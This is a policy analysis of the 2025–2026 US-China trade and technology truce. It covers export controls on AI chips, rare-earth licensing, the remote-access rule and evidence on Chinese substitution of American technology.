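Both governments may have been looking for a level of conflict at which the other had no good response. This fits their move from tariffs to minerals, then to software, fuel and aircraft parts. It also fits what China could have learned from 2022 to 2024, when holding back gained it nothing.

*The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) argues that rare-earth leverage wears out as buyers find other suppliers, whereas each new generation of American chips renews the leverage from chip controls. But Camba doesn't expect new mines and refineries to reduce China's advantage significantly before the early 2030s, and admits that Beijing's threat won a pause in the Affiliates Rule. Neither round lasted long enough to test whose leverage would run out first.

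The settlements suggest that neither side had dominance, since a government that had it should have demanded more. China got one new rule suspended, but the older chip controls, which did it far more harm, stayed in place. The United States got the October rules suspended but not the April licensing. Each side could block the other's latest step but couldn't reverse the earlier ones. China may have gained more than the suspension, though, since CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then avoided new controls for fear of upsetting the truce.

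### Why both rounds stopped

Visible damage is a good explanation for the June settlement. By then, manufacturers were running short of magnets, ethane exporters had cargoes they couldn't deliver, and Chinese chip designers had lost access to essential software. Each government could end some of its own losses by lifting a restriction it had only just imposed, so neither had to abandon a long-standing policy.

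In the autumn round, the two leaders settled before most of the October rules had taken effect. They seem to have acted on the damage they expected, having seen in the spring how quickly a magnet shortage could affect factories. If governments stopped only after suffering damage, this round should have lasted at least into December.

Both governments also had a timetable for reaching a deal. The tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November, and Trump and Xi already planned to be in South Korea at the end of October. China had delayed its rules on foreign-made goods until 1 December, and Trump had set his 100 percent tariff for 1 November, so each threat left time to negotiate. The Affiliates Rule and the spring letters, by contrast, had taken effect at once. A similar agreement reached without a deadline or a planned summit would suggest that the timetable mattered less than the fear of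 shortages.

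## The truce from November 2025 to December 2026

In November 2025, the United States promised to suspend the Affiliates Rule until a fixed date, and China promised the same for its October package and the minerals clause of Announcement 46. Neither government repealed these rules. Both have kept their promises so far, although both added new restrictions in 2026.

### Suspensions that run out

Unlike most trade agreements, this truce ends unless both governments keep renewing it, because suspended rules return automatically when their suspensions expire. Each government can therefore threaten to let its suspensions expire, which would require no new action.

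A lapse in the truce would be hard to interpret. Chinese companies would lose their suppliers whether the Affiliates Rule came back because officials in Washington hadn't agreed on an extension in time or because the White House had restored it on purpose. Most of China's October rules would also be in force for the first time, so nobody knows how strictly MOFCOM could enforce them.

The two governments have renewed the truce once. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its extension on 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end. MOFCOM announced its own extension the same day, which AsiaOne describes as part of a broader suspension of tariffs and countermeasures during talks on a lasting trade deal. Both extensions were planned in advance. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced in September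 that the truce would run to 10 January 2027.

The Affiliates Rule and China's October rules will return on 10 January unless the governments act again. The minerals clause is suspended until 27 January, because China extended its suspensions by two months and their original end dates were also 17 days apart. If the talks failed, Beijing would still have the minerals clause in reserve for 17 days after the other rules returned.

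Short extensions put pressure on negotiators, but they also create more chances for the truce to lapse by accident. Suppose each government has a 95 percent chance of renewing on time. With yearly suspensions, the truce has a 90 percent chance (0.95²) of surviving a year. With two-month suspensions, there are six renewals a year, and the chance falls to 54 percent (0.95¹²). The real chances aren't independent, since two leaders who have just met will probably both renew. On the other hand, a government that thinks its rival is cheating can let its own suspension lapse after only two months instead of a year.

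### The H200 and the summits

The biggest change in US chip policy during the truce was to loosen export controls. In December 2025, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. The chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20. BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026 by issuing the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now decide on H200 applications case by case, whereas previously they would have refused most of them.

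Beijing was slow to accept the H200. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officers had told agents the chip could not enter the country. Two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under its licences and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the previous quarter.

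The 25 percent fee may have put some buyers off, but Beijing also had reason to steer companies toward Huawei's chips. Permission to buy American chips is therefore worth less in a negotiation than it seems in Washington. If Beijing doesn't want its companies to use the permission, it has no reason to offer anything in return.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for tariff cuts worth $30 billion, better communication about AI risks, and the extension to 10 January. The Board of Trade, which the governments set up after the May summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Its agricultural working group was due to meet next. George Chen of the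 consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that the two sides might want to begin with something easy, such as farm goods, to build trust before turning to AI and chips.

That is how Osgood's GRIT would start. But the truce suspends export controls as well as farm tariffs, so success with soybeans doesn't determine what will happen to the Affiliates Rule in January.

### Retaliation outside the truce

The truce covers only a few rules, and Washington kept issuing others. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, banned imports of Chinese drones. On 30 July the two countries' chief trade negotiators held a video call. The next day the Department of Homeland Security added 43 Chinese companies to a list that bars imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang.

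China retaliated on 5 August. Wu and Leung (2026), in *China announces countermeasures against Washington, including controls on drone exports*, describe the main steps:

- case-by-case review of exports to the United States of controlled drones, drone parts and drone technology
- a ban on dealings between Chinese organisations and six American ones
- a ban on business in China for Compliance Testing, a company that had worked with the FCC
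- an end to factory inspections by American firms for China's compulsory safety certificate
- a national security investigation into imported printing software and office equipment

*Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) reports that China had never before punished companies for helping to enforce the forced-labour law. MOFCOM still called the package "generally restrained" in a statement that Global Times carried in *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

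Both descriptions are partly right. The package was broad, but most of it matched the American measures in kind. China answered a drone ban with drone controls and barred six organisations after Washington had listed 43. MOFCOM also complained about American restrictions on testing laboratories, and its own measures affected a testing company and factory inspectors. Schelling thought replies in kind were easier to interpret, and that seems to have been true here. Later in August Beijing protested against new US tariffs on drones, but the September summit went ahead and the truce was extended.

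MOFCOM also presented the package as an answer to a series of FCC measures on telecoms operators, routers, submarine cables and other goods, all taken since the Busan meeting. China had responded to many of these only with protests at the time. It seems to have saved up its complaints and responded to them together, which fits neither a tit-for-tat strategy nor a forgiving one.

In October Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. The order limits what the US government buys, as the Micron decision limited Chinese purchases in 2023, and does not reduce China's access to technology. MOFCOM protested on 20 October and promised "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), but announced no countermeasure.

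Neither government brought back a suspended rule during these disputes. Keeping those rules suspended may have become the kind of limit that Schelling thought rivals could recognise without talking, because everyone can see whether a rule such as the Affiliates Rule is in force. A limit on new drone controls would be harder to recognise, since nobody can say how many would be too many.

### The remote-access rule

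The truce's hardest test came on 16 November 2026, when BIS filed a rule on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in other countries. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen three days later, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

The rule requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Developers train leading AI models on tens of thousands of such chips, so the limit allows for ordinary business use but not for a Chinese company to train a leading model abroad without triggering the licence requirement.

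Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS tried to prevent the workarounds that had weakened its earlier thresholds. Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting chips between several sites, because BIS treats linked data centres that share work as a single data centre. They also can't install the chips for a permitted customer and then transfer them to a Chinese one, because the requirement covers later changes of use. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk restrictions on future supplies.

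BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there may pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. In the same document, BIS withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. That changed little in practice, since BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme.

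The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the remote access rule and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent runs the Treasury and has led the talks with China, so at least one of the people responsible for the truce must have known about the rule. Poor coordination therefore can't explain its timing, though it could explain why BIS issued rules at bad moments in the 2025 trade talks.

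The timing may still have had more to do with American politics than with China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days after he left. Officials probably did not write such a detailed rule in four days, and Morrison Foerster notes that lawyers had expected parts of it. The scandal probably determined when Washington acted, much as the Affiliates Rule seems to have determined when China issued its October package.

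Beijing responded on 17 November. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But "denial" is a better word than "coercion", because Washington made no demand that China could meet to have the rule lifted. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes MOFCOM as saying that China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way".

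Two days later Trump and Xi talked for an hour. Trump said the two countries would never have a problem while he and Xi were in charge, and Xi spoke of managing differences. On 24 November China extended the suspension of the minerals clause.

China had announced no countermeasure to the rule by early December. Replying on 1 December to a US warning about the risks of doing business in China, MOFCOM again criticised American export controls, but Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026) mentions no new restriction. Beijing could have retaliated quietly by slowing rare-earth licences, which would take outsiders months to detect in customs figures.

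### Forgiveness, postponement or indifference?

China extended American buyers' access to its minerals eight days after a major American restriction. The extension was probably part of the two governments' September agreement to continue the truce into January, since it lasts the same two months as the other extensions. If so, China kept a promise despite provocation, which is some evidence of restraint, though weaker evidence than a new concession would be. Alternatively, China may have been forgiving the restriction, as a government following generous tit-for-tat might.

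MOFCOM's threat is also evidence against forgiveness, because China could have protested in the general terms it used in October if it had wanted to let the matter drop.

Alternatively, the rule may have mattered little to Beijing. Chinese officials had been in no hurry to import H200s, and they may not mind if companies that rented American chips in Malaysia have to use Huawei's instead. Data-centre operators in other countries will bear the first losses. But China's chipmakers can't yet make enough chips to replace the American ones, and a government that didn't care about the rule would have had no reason to threaten countermeasures, since it would lose credibility if it didn't carry them out.

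Postponement explains more of the evidence. MOFCOM made its threat conditional on what Washington does next, and Washington still has several chances to soften the rule. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, and existing data centres have until 17 February to comply. Trump and Xi also expect to meet in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the negotiators might use all the time until the January deadline. China's behaviour in August is also consistent with postponement, because it let American measures accumulate before replying.

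What China does in January should help to separate these explanations. If Beijing is postponing its response, it will ask for changes to the remote-access rule as part of any extension of the truce, and may retaliate if it gets none. If it has forgiven the rule or never cared much about it, it should extend the truce without raising the subject. Outsiders could not tell those last two apart, and American officials might draw the wrong lesson from either. If they conclude that China will tolerate new chip controls, they are likely to issue more.

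### The defence bill

Congress may restrict chips further before the leaders can agree on anything. Three bills are due to go into the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Faisal sets out the three bills' terms.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict remote access |
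| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after 150 days for partner countries to align their own rules |

Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned outright from doing so. In July, Beijing had already condemned the plan to put the measures in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Nvidia scandal therefore strengthened a campaign that was already well under way.

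The bills aren't yet law. In *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

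A statutory ban would change the truce more than another BIS rule would, because BIS can suspend its own rules overnight, but the president can't trade away an act of Congress. Even the 30-day review would make American promises less reliable. Suppose Beijing thinks Trump would keep a promise to license some chip 80 percent of the time. Conceding is then worthwhile for Beijing only if the restriction does at least 1.25 times as much harm as complying would. If Beijing also expects Congress to block half of those licences, the chance of relief falls to 40 percent and the threshold rises to 2.5 times.

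### Should governments bargain over security controls?

CSIS argues that governments should not bargain over security controls, because doing so makes their next security claim harder to believe. The rival then expects to bargain its way out of the next control, and allies who gave up sales for security reasons feel cheated. The H20 licences of 2025 are the best example.

Many in Congress think the truce stopped Washington from issuing controls it needed. Senate Democrats pressed Trump over chip exports during Xi's visit in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). When BIS finally restricted remote access, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said that America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale" to its main enemy. He added in the same statement, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule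 Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), that China had used the loophole for years.

Washington issued the remote-access rule and the truce held, which gives this side some support. But if China is only postponing its reply, it is too early to say the earlier caution was unnecessary.

The argument for bargaining is that rivals can stop a round of escalation only if each has something to give back. Washington and Beijing halted two rounds, in June and October 2025, by suspending measures against each other. If Washington had refused on principle to discuss export controls, it could still have offered tariff cuts, but Beijing's main complaint in May was about chips and software. Drezner's theory of sanctions supports this view for equal exchanges of concessions, because neither rival need fear that the deal will leave it weaker in the next dispute.

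CSIS seems right about controls that are meant for denial. But most of the bargaining in 2025 concerned measures that governments had just introduced as pressure, such as the ethane licences, and trading those away did little damage to anyone's credibility. The difficult cases are the many measures that fall between denial and pressure. The Affiliates Rule, for example, closes a real loophole, yet Washington has suspended it for fourteen months in exchange for rare earths.

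MOFCOM says the United States has stretched the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies, and that new controls violate the "important consensus" between the two leaders. Beijing therefore treats the truce as a promise to add no restrictions of any kind, while Washington acts as though it promised only to suspend particular rules. The Geneva agreement broke down over much the same difference. Beijing describes its new laws as defensive and a normal part of building a legal system, even though it has repeatedly suspended its own controls as part of a deal.

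### Possible guardrails

CSIS proposes that the two countries discuss their standards for listing companies and how far their controls should reach into other countries, instead of bargaining over individual controls.

The reach of export controls over foreign companies is a promising subject for negotiation because the two countries' systems are similar in this respect. A promise by both governments not to apply their 50 percent ownership tests without notice would limit each in nearly the same way, whereas nobody can say how much gallium is worth one advanced chip. The promise would also reassure countries such as the Netherlands and Malaysia, whose companies may otherwise have to obey two sets of rules.

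Standards for listing companies, such as advance notice, could prevent some provocations. MOFCOM was especially angry that Washington had listed more than 40 companies the day after the July video call. Advance notice could have shown that the call wasn't a trick, even though the listing would still have been unwelcome. When a restriction is meant to deny buyers a technology, however, notice gives them time to stockpile, which is why BIS gave so little warning in 2022. Advance notice would therefore suit import bans better than controls on chipmaking tools.

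The governments could already hold such talks in the Board of Trade or in an AI dialogue that MOFCOM urged Washington to use in October. Agreement would be harder, because negotiating standards for the Entity List would require Beijing to accept that Washington may list Chinese companies at all, and Washington to let a rival help decide how it does so.

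## What the restrictions did to firms, trade and substitution

When Washington or Beijing suspends a restriction, trade returns to its old pattern only if the companies that adapted to the restriction undo those changes. Researchers know most about American suppliers, many of which publish their accounts, and least about Chinese firms that don't, such as Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries.

### American suppliers

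In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied 156 US suppliers to Chinese firms that BIS put on the Entity List or two similar lists between 2010 and 2022. They compared each supplier's share price with the price a standard market model predicted. They compared suppliers' sales and jobs with those of similarly sized firms in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customer. This second comparison ran from three years before a listing to three years after.

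Within 20 days of a listing, suppliers' shares fell an average of 2.5 percent relative to what the model predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost about $130 billion. Revenue fell 8.6 percent and employment 6.6 percent relative to the comparison firms, while capital investment hardly changed. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list, perhaps fearing that these would be listed next or would pass goods on to listed firms. They didn't find enough customers elsewhere to make up for the ones they lost.

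The $130 billion is investors' estimate of future losses, not losses the companies had already taken. The revenue and job figures leave out 17 cases in which the first listing hardly affected the supplier. Crosignani and colleagues found similar but less precise results when they included those cases.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* is more reassuring. It sorted 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries by whether their managers had told investors that the controls affected them, then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. Companies affected by the October 2022 rules raised research spending by 68 percent, and unaffected ones by 27 percent. After the Huawei listing in 2019, both groups raised spending by about 30 percent.

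The two studies are compatible because a company can lose Chinese customers and still spend more on research. CSIS acknowledges that the 2022 rules restricted the firms gaining most from the AI boom. If those firms would have raised research spending by 80 percent without the controls, the controls reduced the increase by 12 percentage points, even though the comparison seems to show a gain of 41. CSIS also chose companies that were in a major share index in September 2024, which leaves out any that had done badly enough to drop out by then.

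The controls therefore didn't stop chip companies from investing during a boom, but they might do more harm in a slump. ITIF, a Washington think tank, estimates that US chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year of a complete break with the Chinese market, which would be a much harsher policy than the present one.

### Waiting for a licence

Exporters can lose business even if the government eventually approves a sale. In March 2026 CSIS surveyed semiconductor and information technology companies about licensing delays in 2025. Reviews took more than 180 days on average for 56 percent of the companies, and more than 300 days for 33 percent. Fifty-four percent said they had lost business because of the delays.

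CSIS also reports that 58 percent lost customers to foreign competitors. This is presumably a share of the companies that lost business, since fewer than 58 percent of all respondents lost any. If so, about 31 percent of all respondents lost customers to foreign competitors. Companies with complaints may have been more willing to answer the survey, so the true shares could be lower.

When licensing is slow, a promise to grant licences may be a less valuable concession than lifting the licence requirement, which brings relief immediately. An American exporter facing a 180-day review, for example, would still be waiting when a two-month extension of the truce ran out.

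### Minerals, magnets and idle factories

China began licensing gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, and its customs data show no exports of either metal that month. Shipments resumed once MOFCOM started approving applications, but the data show none to the United States in the first ten months of 2024. Direct trade had already stopped when Announcement 46 banned exports of both metals to the United States that December. American buyers could still get the metals from other countries, so China's threat to punish re-exporters may have mattered more than the ban on direct exports.

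Prices outside China rose steeply. Germanium cost just over $1,000 a kilogram in early 2023 and nearly $5,000 by September 2025. Some of that increase probably came from nervous buyers stockpiling.

The export licensing that China introduced for rare earths in April 2025 did more visible damage. In May China exported about 1,240 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, 74 percent less than a year earlier, and only 46 of them went to the United States. The price of dysprosium in Europe roughly tripled within weeks. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May, Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines.

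These figures show that magnet exports continued in May, so CSIS goes too far in saying that China stopped all rare-earth exports that month. The claim may be true of the controlled kinds, since some magnets contain none of the seven licensed elements. The shortage reached car factories within two months, much sooner than a chip restriction would normally hurt a buyer whose machines still work.

Trade recovered quickly but unevenly after the London settlement. Magnet exports more than doubled in June 2025, and *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that they set a record in the first half of 2026. Magnets flowed freely to most countries, but China restricted supplies to Japan and held back those to the United States. The United States received 512 tonnes in August 2026, 20 percent less than in July and 13 percent less than a year earlier, according to *China rare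 earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (MiningMX, 2026).

The August fall followed China's retaliation over drones and forced-labour listings, but one month's figures can't show that the two were connected. American buyers may instead have ordered less.

Overall rare-earth figures are even harder to interpret. ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026), a Russian news report, says export volume fell 8.7 percent in January to October 2026. Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026) reports that the value of rare-earth exports in October was 45 percent higher than a year earlier. The two figures cover different periods, and a tonne of cheap cerium counts the same in the volume figure as a tonne of terbium, which costs hundreds of times more. Someone checking whether Beijing is keeping its promises would need figures for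 each element and each country.

### How far China has replaced American technology

China is still far from self-sufficient in chipmaking tools. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* estimates that Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein puts the share at 15 percent. Nearly all of the Chinese-made equipment was for older kinds of chips. An opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus puts the share at 13.6 percent for 2024, against a target of about 50 percent for 2025. These estimates use different methods, so they don't show how fast the share is growing.

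Money is not the main obstacle to China replacing its foreign suppliers. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* notes that in May 2024 Beijing announced a $47.5 billion chip fund, its third in a decade. Chinese factories also bought large numbers of foreign machines while they still could, and by 2024 executives at some toolmakers thought many were still waiting to be installed. These stocks let China expand production without having replaced the foreign suppliers.

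Chinese companies are using more domestic AI chips, but Huawei's projected capacity is shrinking relative to Nvidia's because Nvidia is growing faster. Smuggling fills part of the gap. Camba cites a median estimate of 140,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024, equal to 6 to 10 percent of the country's AI computing capacity.

In chip design software, the evidence is about funding, which Beijing shifted to local suppliers during the 2025 restriction and kept up afterwards. But a funded company may still lack a competitive product, and chip designers who switch must retrain their engineers and check that the new software works with the factory that will make their chips.

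Chinese developers have also tried to reduce their reliance on foreign technology. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, find that Chinese research shifted toward methods that save computing power after the 2022 controls. They also find that around major US policy announcements, programmers made more copies of China-linked open AI projects to work on. The weekly increase was 0.131 copies per project larger than for US-linked projects, or about one extra copy every seven or eight weeks. Jin and colleagues call this an association, and popular model releases in the same weeks could also have produced it.

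### What AI developers say about losing rented chips

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes how two Chinese developers expect the November remote-access rule to affect them. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the company said the interval could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. Its rival Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date, and the rule could delay the model until 2027.

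The rule took effect only on the 19th, so it probably didn't cause Z.ai to miss its November date. One source partly blamed the delay on American companies' better defences against distillation (training a model on a more capable model's answers). Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cutoff, but the rule still allows limited rented computing without a licence.

Even so, these accounts make it harder to believe that Chinese companies can easily switch to Huawei's chips. Beijing might accept the delays for the sake of self-sufficiency, but they would hurt developers. On 23 November, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, better design can make up for some of the missing chips.

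The rule may also have lasting effects on the data centres. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November, and Asian data centres began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. If those clients sign long contracts, Chinese developers may find little capacity to rent even if Washington withdraws the rule.

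### Controls or industrial policy?

Chinese substitution after a US control may have causes other than the control. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that a 2006 Chinese plan already called for self-sufficiency in chips, and that a 2015 roadmap set targets for replacing foreign tools. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the October 2022 rules. China also came to dominate solar-cell manufacturing and the equipment for it without pressure from American export controls.

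CSIS collected data on research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers and found that it grew very fast both before and after the controls, though slightly more slowly since 2021. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that the controls created the boom. Growth may have slowed because the 2022 rules cut toolmakers off from foreign parts and experts, or because their customers were stockpiling foreign machines.

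But subsidies can't easily persuade a chipmaker to replace a reliable foreign machine with an unproven local one, while fear of a cutoff can. So although industrial policy seems to have supplied much of the money for local substitutes, the controls seem to have created many of the customers. In 2019 Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of memory chips, began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain that occupied more than 800 people full-time at the company and its suppliers. No significant US control applied to it at the time, but it had seen what happened to ZTE. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also argues that the controls made China's efforts more unified and urgent.

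An older American rule allows a better test. In 2006 BIS drafted controls on 77 categories of goods that China's military might use, then dropped 18 of the categories before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. General subsidies should have helped both groups, so the comparison helps separate the effect of the controls from that of the subsidies.

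| Outcome after 2007, relative to the comparison group | Change |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of controlled goods | +361% |

The increases in innovation grew over time. This is good evidence that controls can cause innovation in the target country, but BIS chose which goods to drop partly by their military value, and Beijing's 2006 plan may have favoured the same militarily useful technologies that BIS kept under control. In that case, some of the extra research would have happened without the controls. The figures also show that importers didn't fully replace American goods with other foreign ones, and patent applications don't prove that Chinese suppliers filled the gap.

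### Mines and refineries outside China

Camba lists new rare-earth projects outside China, including a planned refinery for samarium and gadolinium in Ontario, a mine with its own processing plant in Australia, a separation plant in Norway and more magnet production in Japan.

Camba expects supplies of light rare earths such as lanthanum and cerium to expand quickly. Dysprosium, terbium and scandium will take longer, because the markets are small and almost all the processing is in China. Beijing's April 2025 licensing covers these three elements but not lanthanum or cerium, so it has kept control of the materials that buyers will find hardest to replace.

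Stockpiles can protect buyers sooner than new mines. Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets, and the US government has enough to keep some defence manufacturing going for several months. A carmaker with a year's stock could have got through the shortage of spring 2025. China's short restrictions do the least to encourage new mines, but stockpiles will make them the first to lose their effect. A two-year cutoff would still do great damage.

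Camba also argues that a rare-earth ban hurts Chinese manufacturers by raising prices at home, citing a 40 percent rise in the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in August 2025. This example is weak because neither element was on the April list. And a ban should lower the Chinese price of the materials it covers, unless traders hoard them.

### What remains after a restriction ends

A restriction does not always have a lasting effect after it is lifted. Magnet exports passed their previous record within about a year of the 2025 shortage. Buyers came back because they still had no better supplier, just as Korean chipmakers kept buying Japanese photoresist.

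The claim holds better for investment. Once a government has paid for a refinery or a company has tested a local machine, much of the money has been spent and the new supplier is available. Funding for Chinese design software is the clearest case in the chip dispute. The restriction was so short that almost all the spending that followed came after it ended. Similarly, Washington agreed its price guarantee for MP Materials a month after the London settlement.

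Trust may not return either. Chinese buyers haven't gone back to Nvidia's licensed chips, although Beijing's own policy explains much of that. Yangtze Memory's campaign shows that companies can react to restrictions nobody has imposed on them, and repealing a rule won't reassure a company that fears the next one.

The studies by Crosignani and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues follow companies after controls begin but don't test what happens when governments lift them, so they can't show how long these effects outlast the controls.

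### Whose leverage is wearing out faster?

| Chokepoint | Substitutes so far | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Huawei's capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 | Projected to fall to 2.2% in 2027 |
| Chipmaking tools | Chinese firms supplied roughly 10 to 15% of China's purchases in 2023 | Growing, but weak in advanced tools |
| Light rare earths | Mines and some refining outside China | Can expand quickly |
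| Heavy rare earths | Very little processing outside China | Large new supply in the early 2030s at best |

If Chinese toolmakers started from 13.6 percent of the home market in 2024 and gained 4 percentage points a year, they would reach about half of it in 2033. The growth rate is invented, and Chinese firms could hold half the market without supplying the most advanced machines. But the calculation suggests that American leverage over tools and Chinese leverage over heavy rare earths could both last into the next decade, much longer than any suspension in the truce.

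Camba argues that American leverage will last longer partly because Chinese companies buy the chips Washington allows, and so fund the research that keeps them dependent. This seemed reasonable in January 2026, when Washington had just approved the H200 for sale to China, but it is less convincing now that Nvidia has stopped selling it there. The widening gap in production supports his conclusion better.

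In *Back & Forth 5*, Macchiavelli argues that controls reduce American leverage by pushing China toward independence. In the same debate, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply that China was seeking independence anyway and that controls have gained time. They note that Chinese developers were paying twice the market price for smuggled chips.

Washington should use its leverage sparingly if controls drive Chinese substitution, but soon if China would build substitutes just as fast without them. The evidence on tools partly supports both views, since Beijing planned to replace foreign tools before the controls, but the controls brought local suppliers more customers. Washington has less reason to hurry with AI chips, because the US lead in production is still growing.

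A long calm could still stop some privately funded light rare earth projects, as falling prices did after 2011, so Beijing has more reason to wait before using its leverage there than the speed of new mining suggests. Calm won't stop projects with guaranteed prices or government owners, and as more of them open, Beijing loses less by using its leverage early. With dysprosium and terbium, it can wait several years unless it comes to believe that foreign refineries will be ready sooner.
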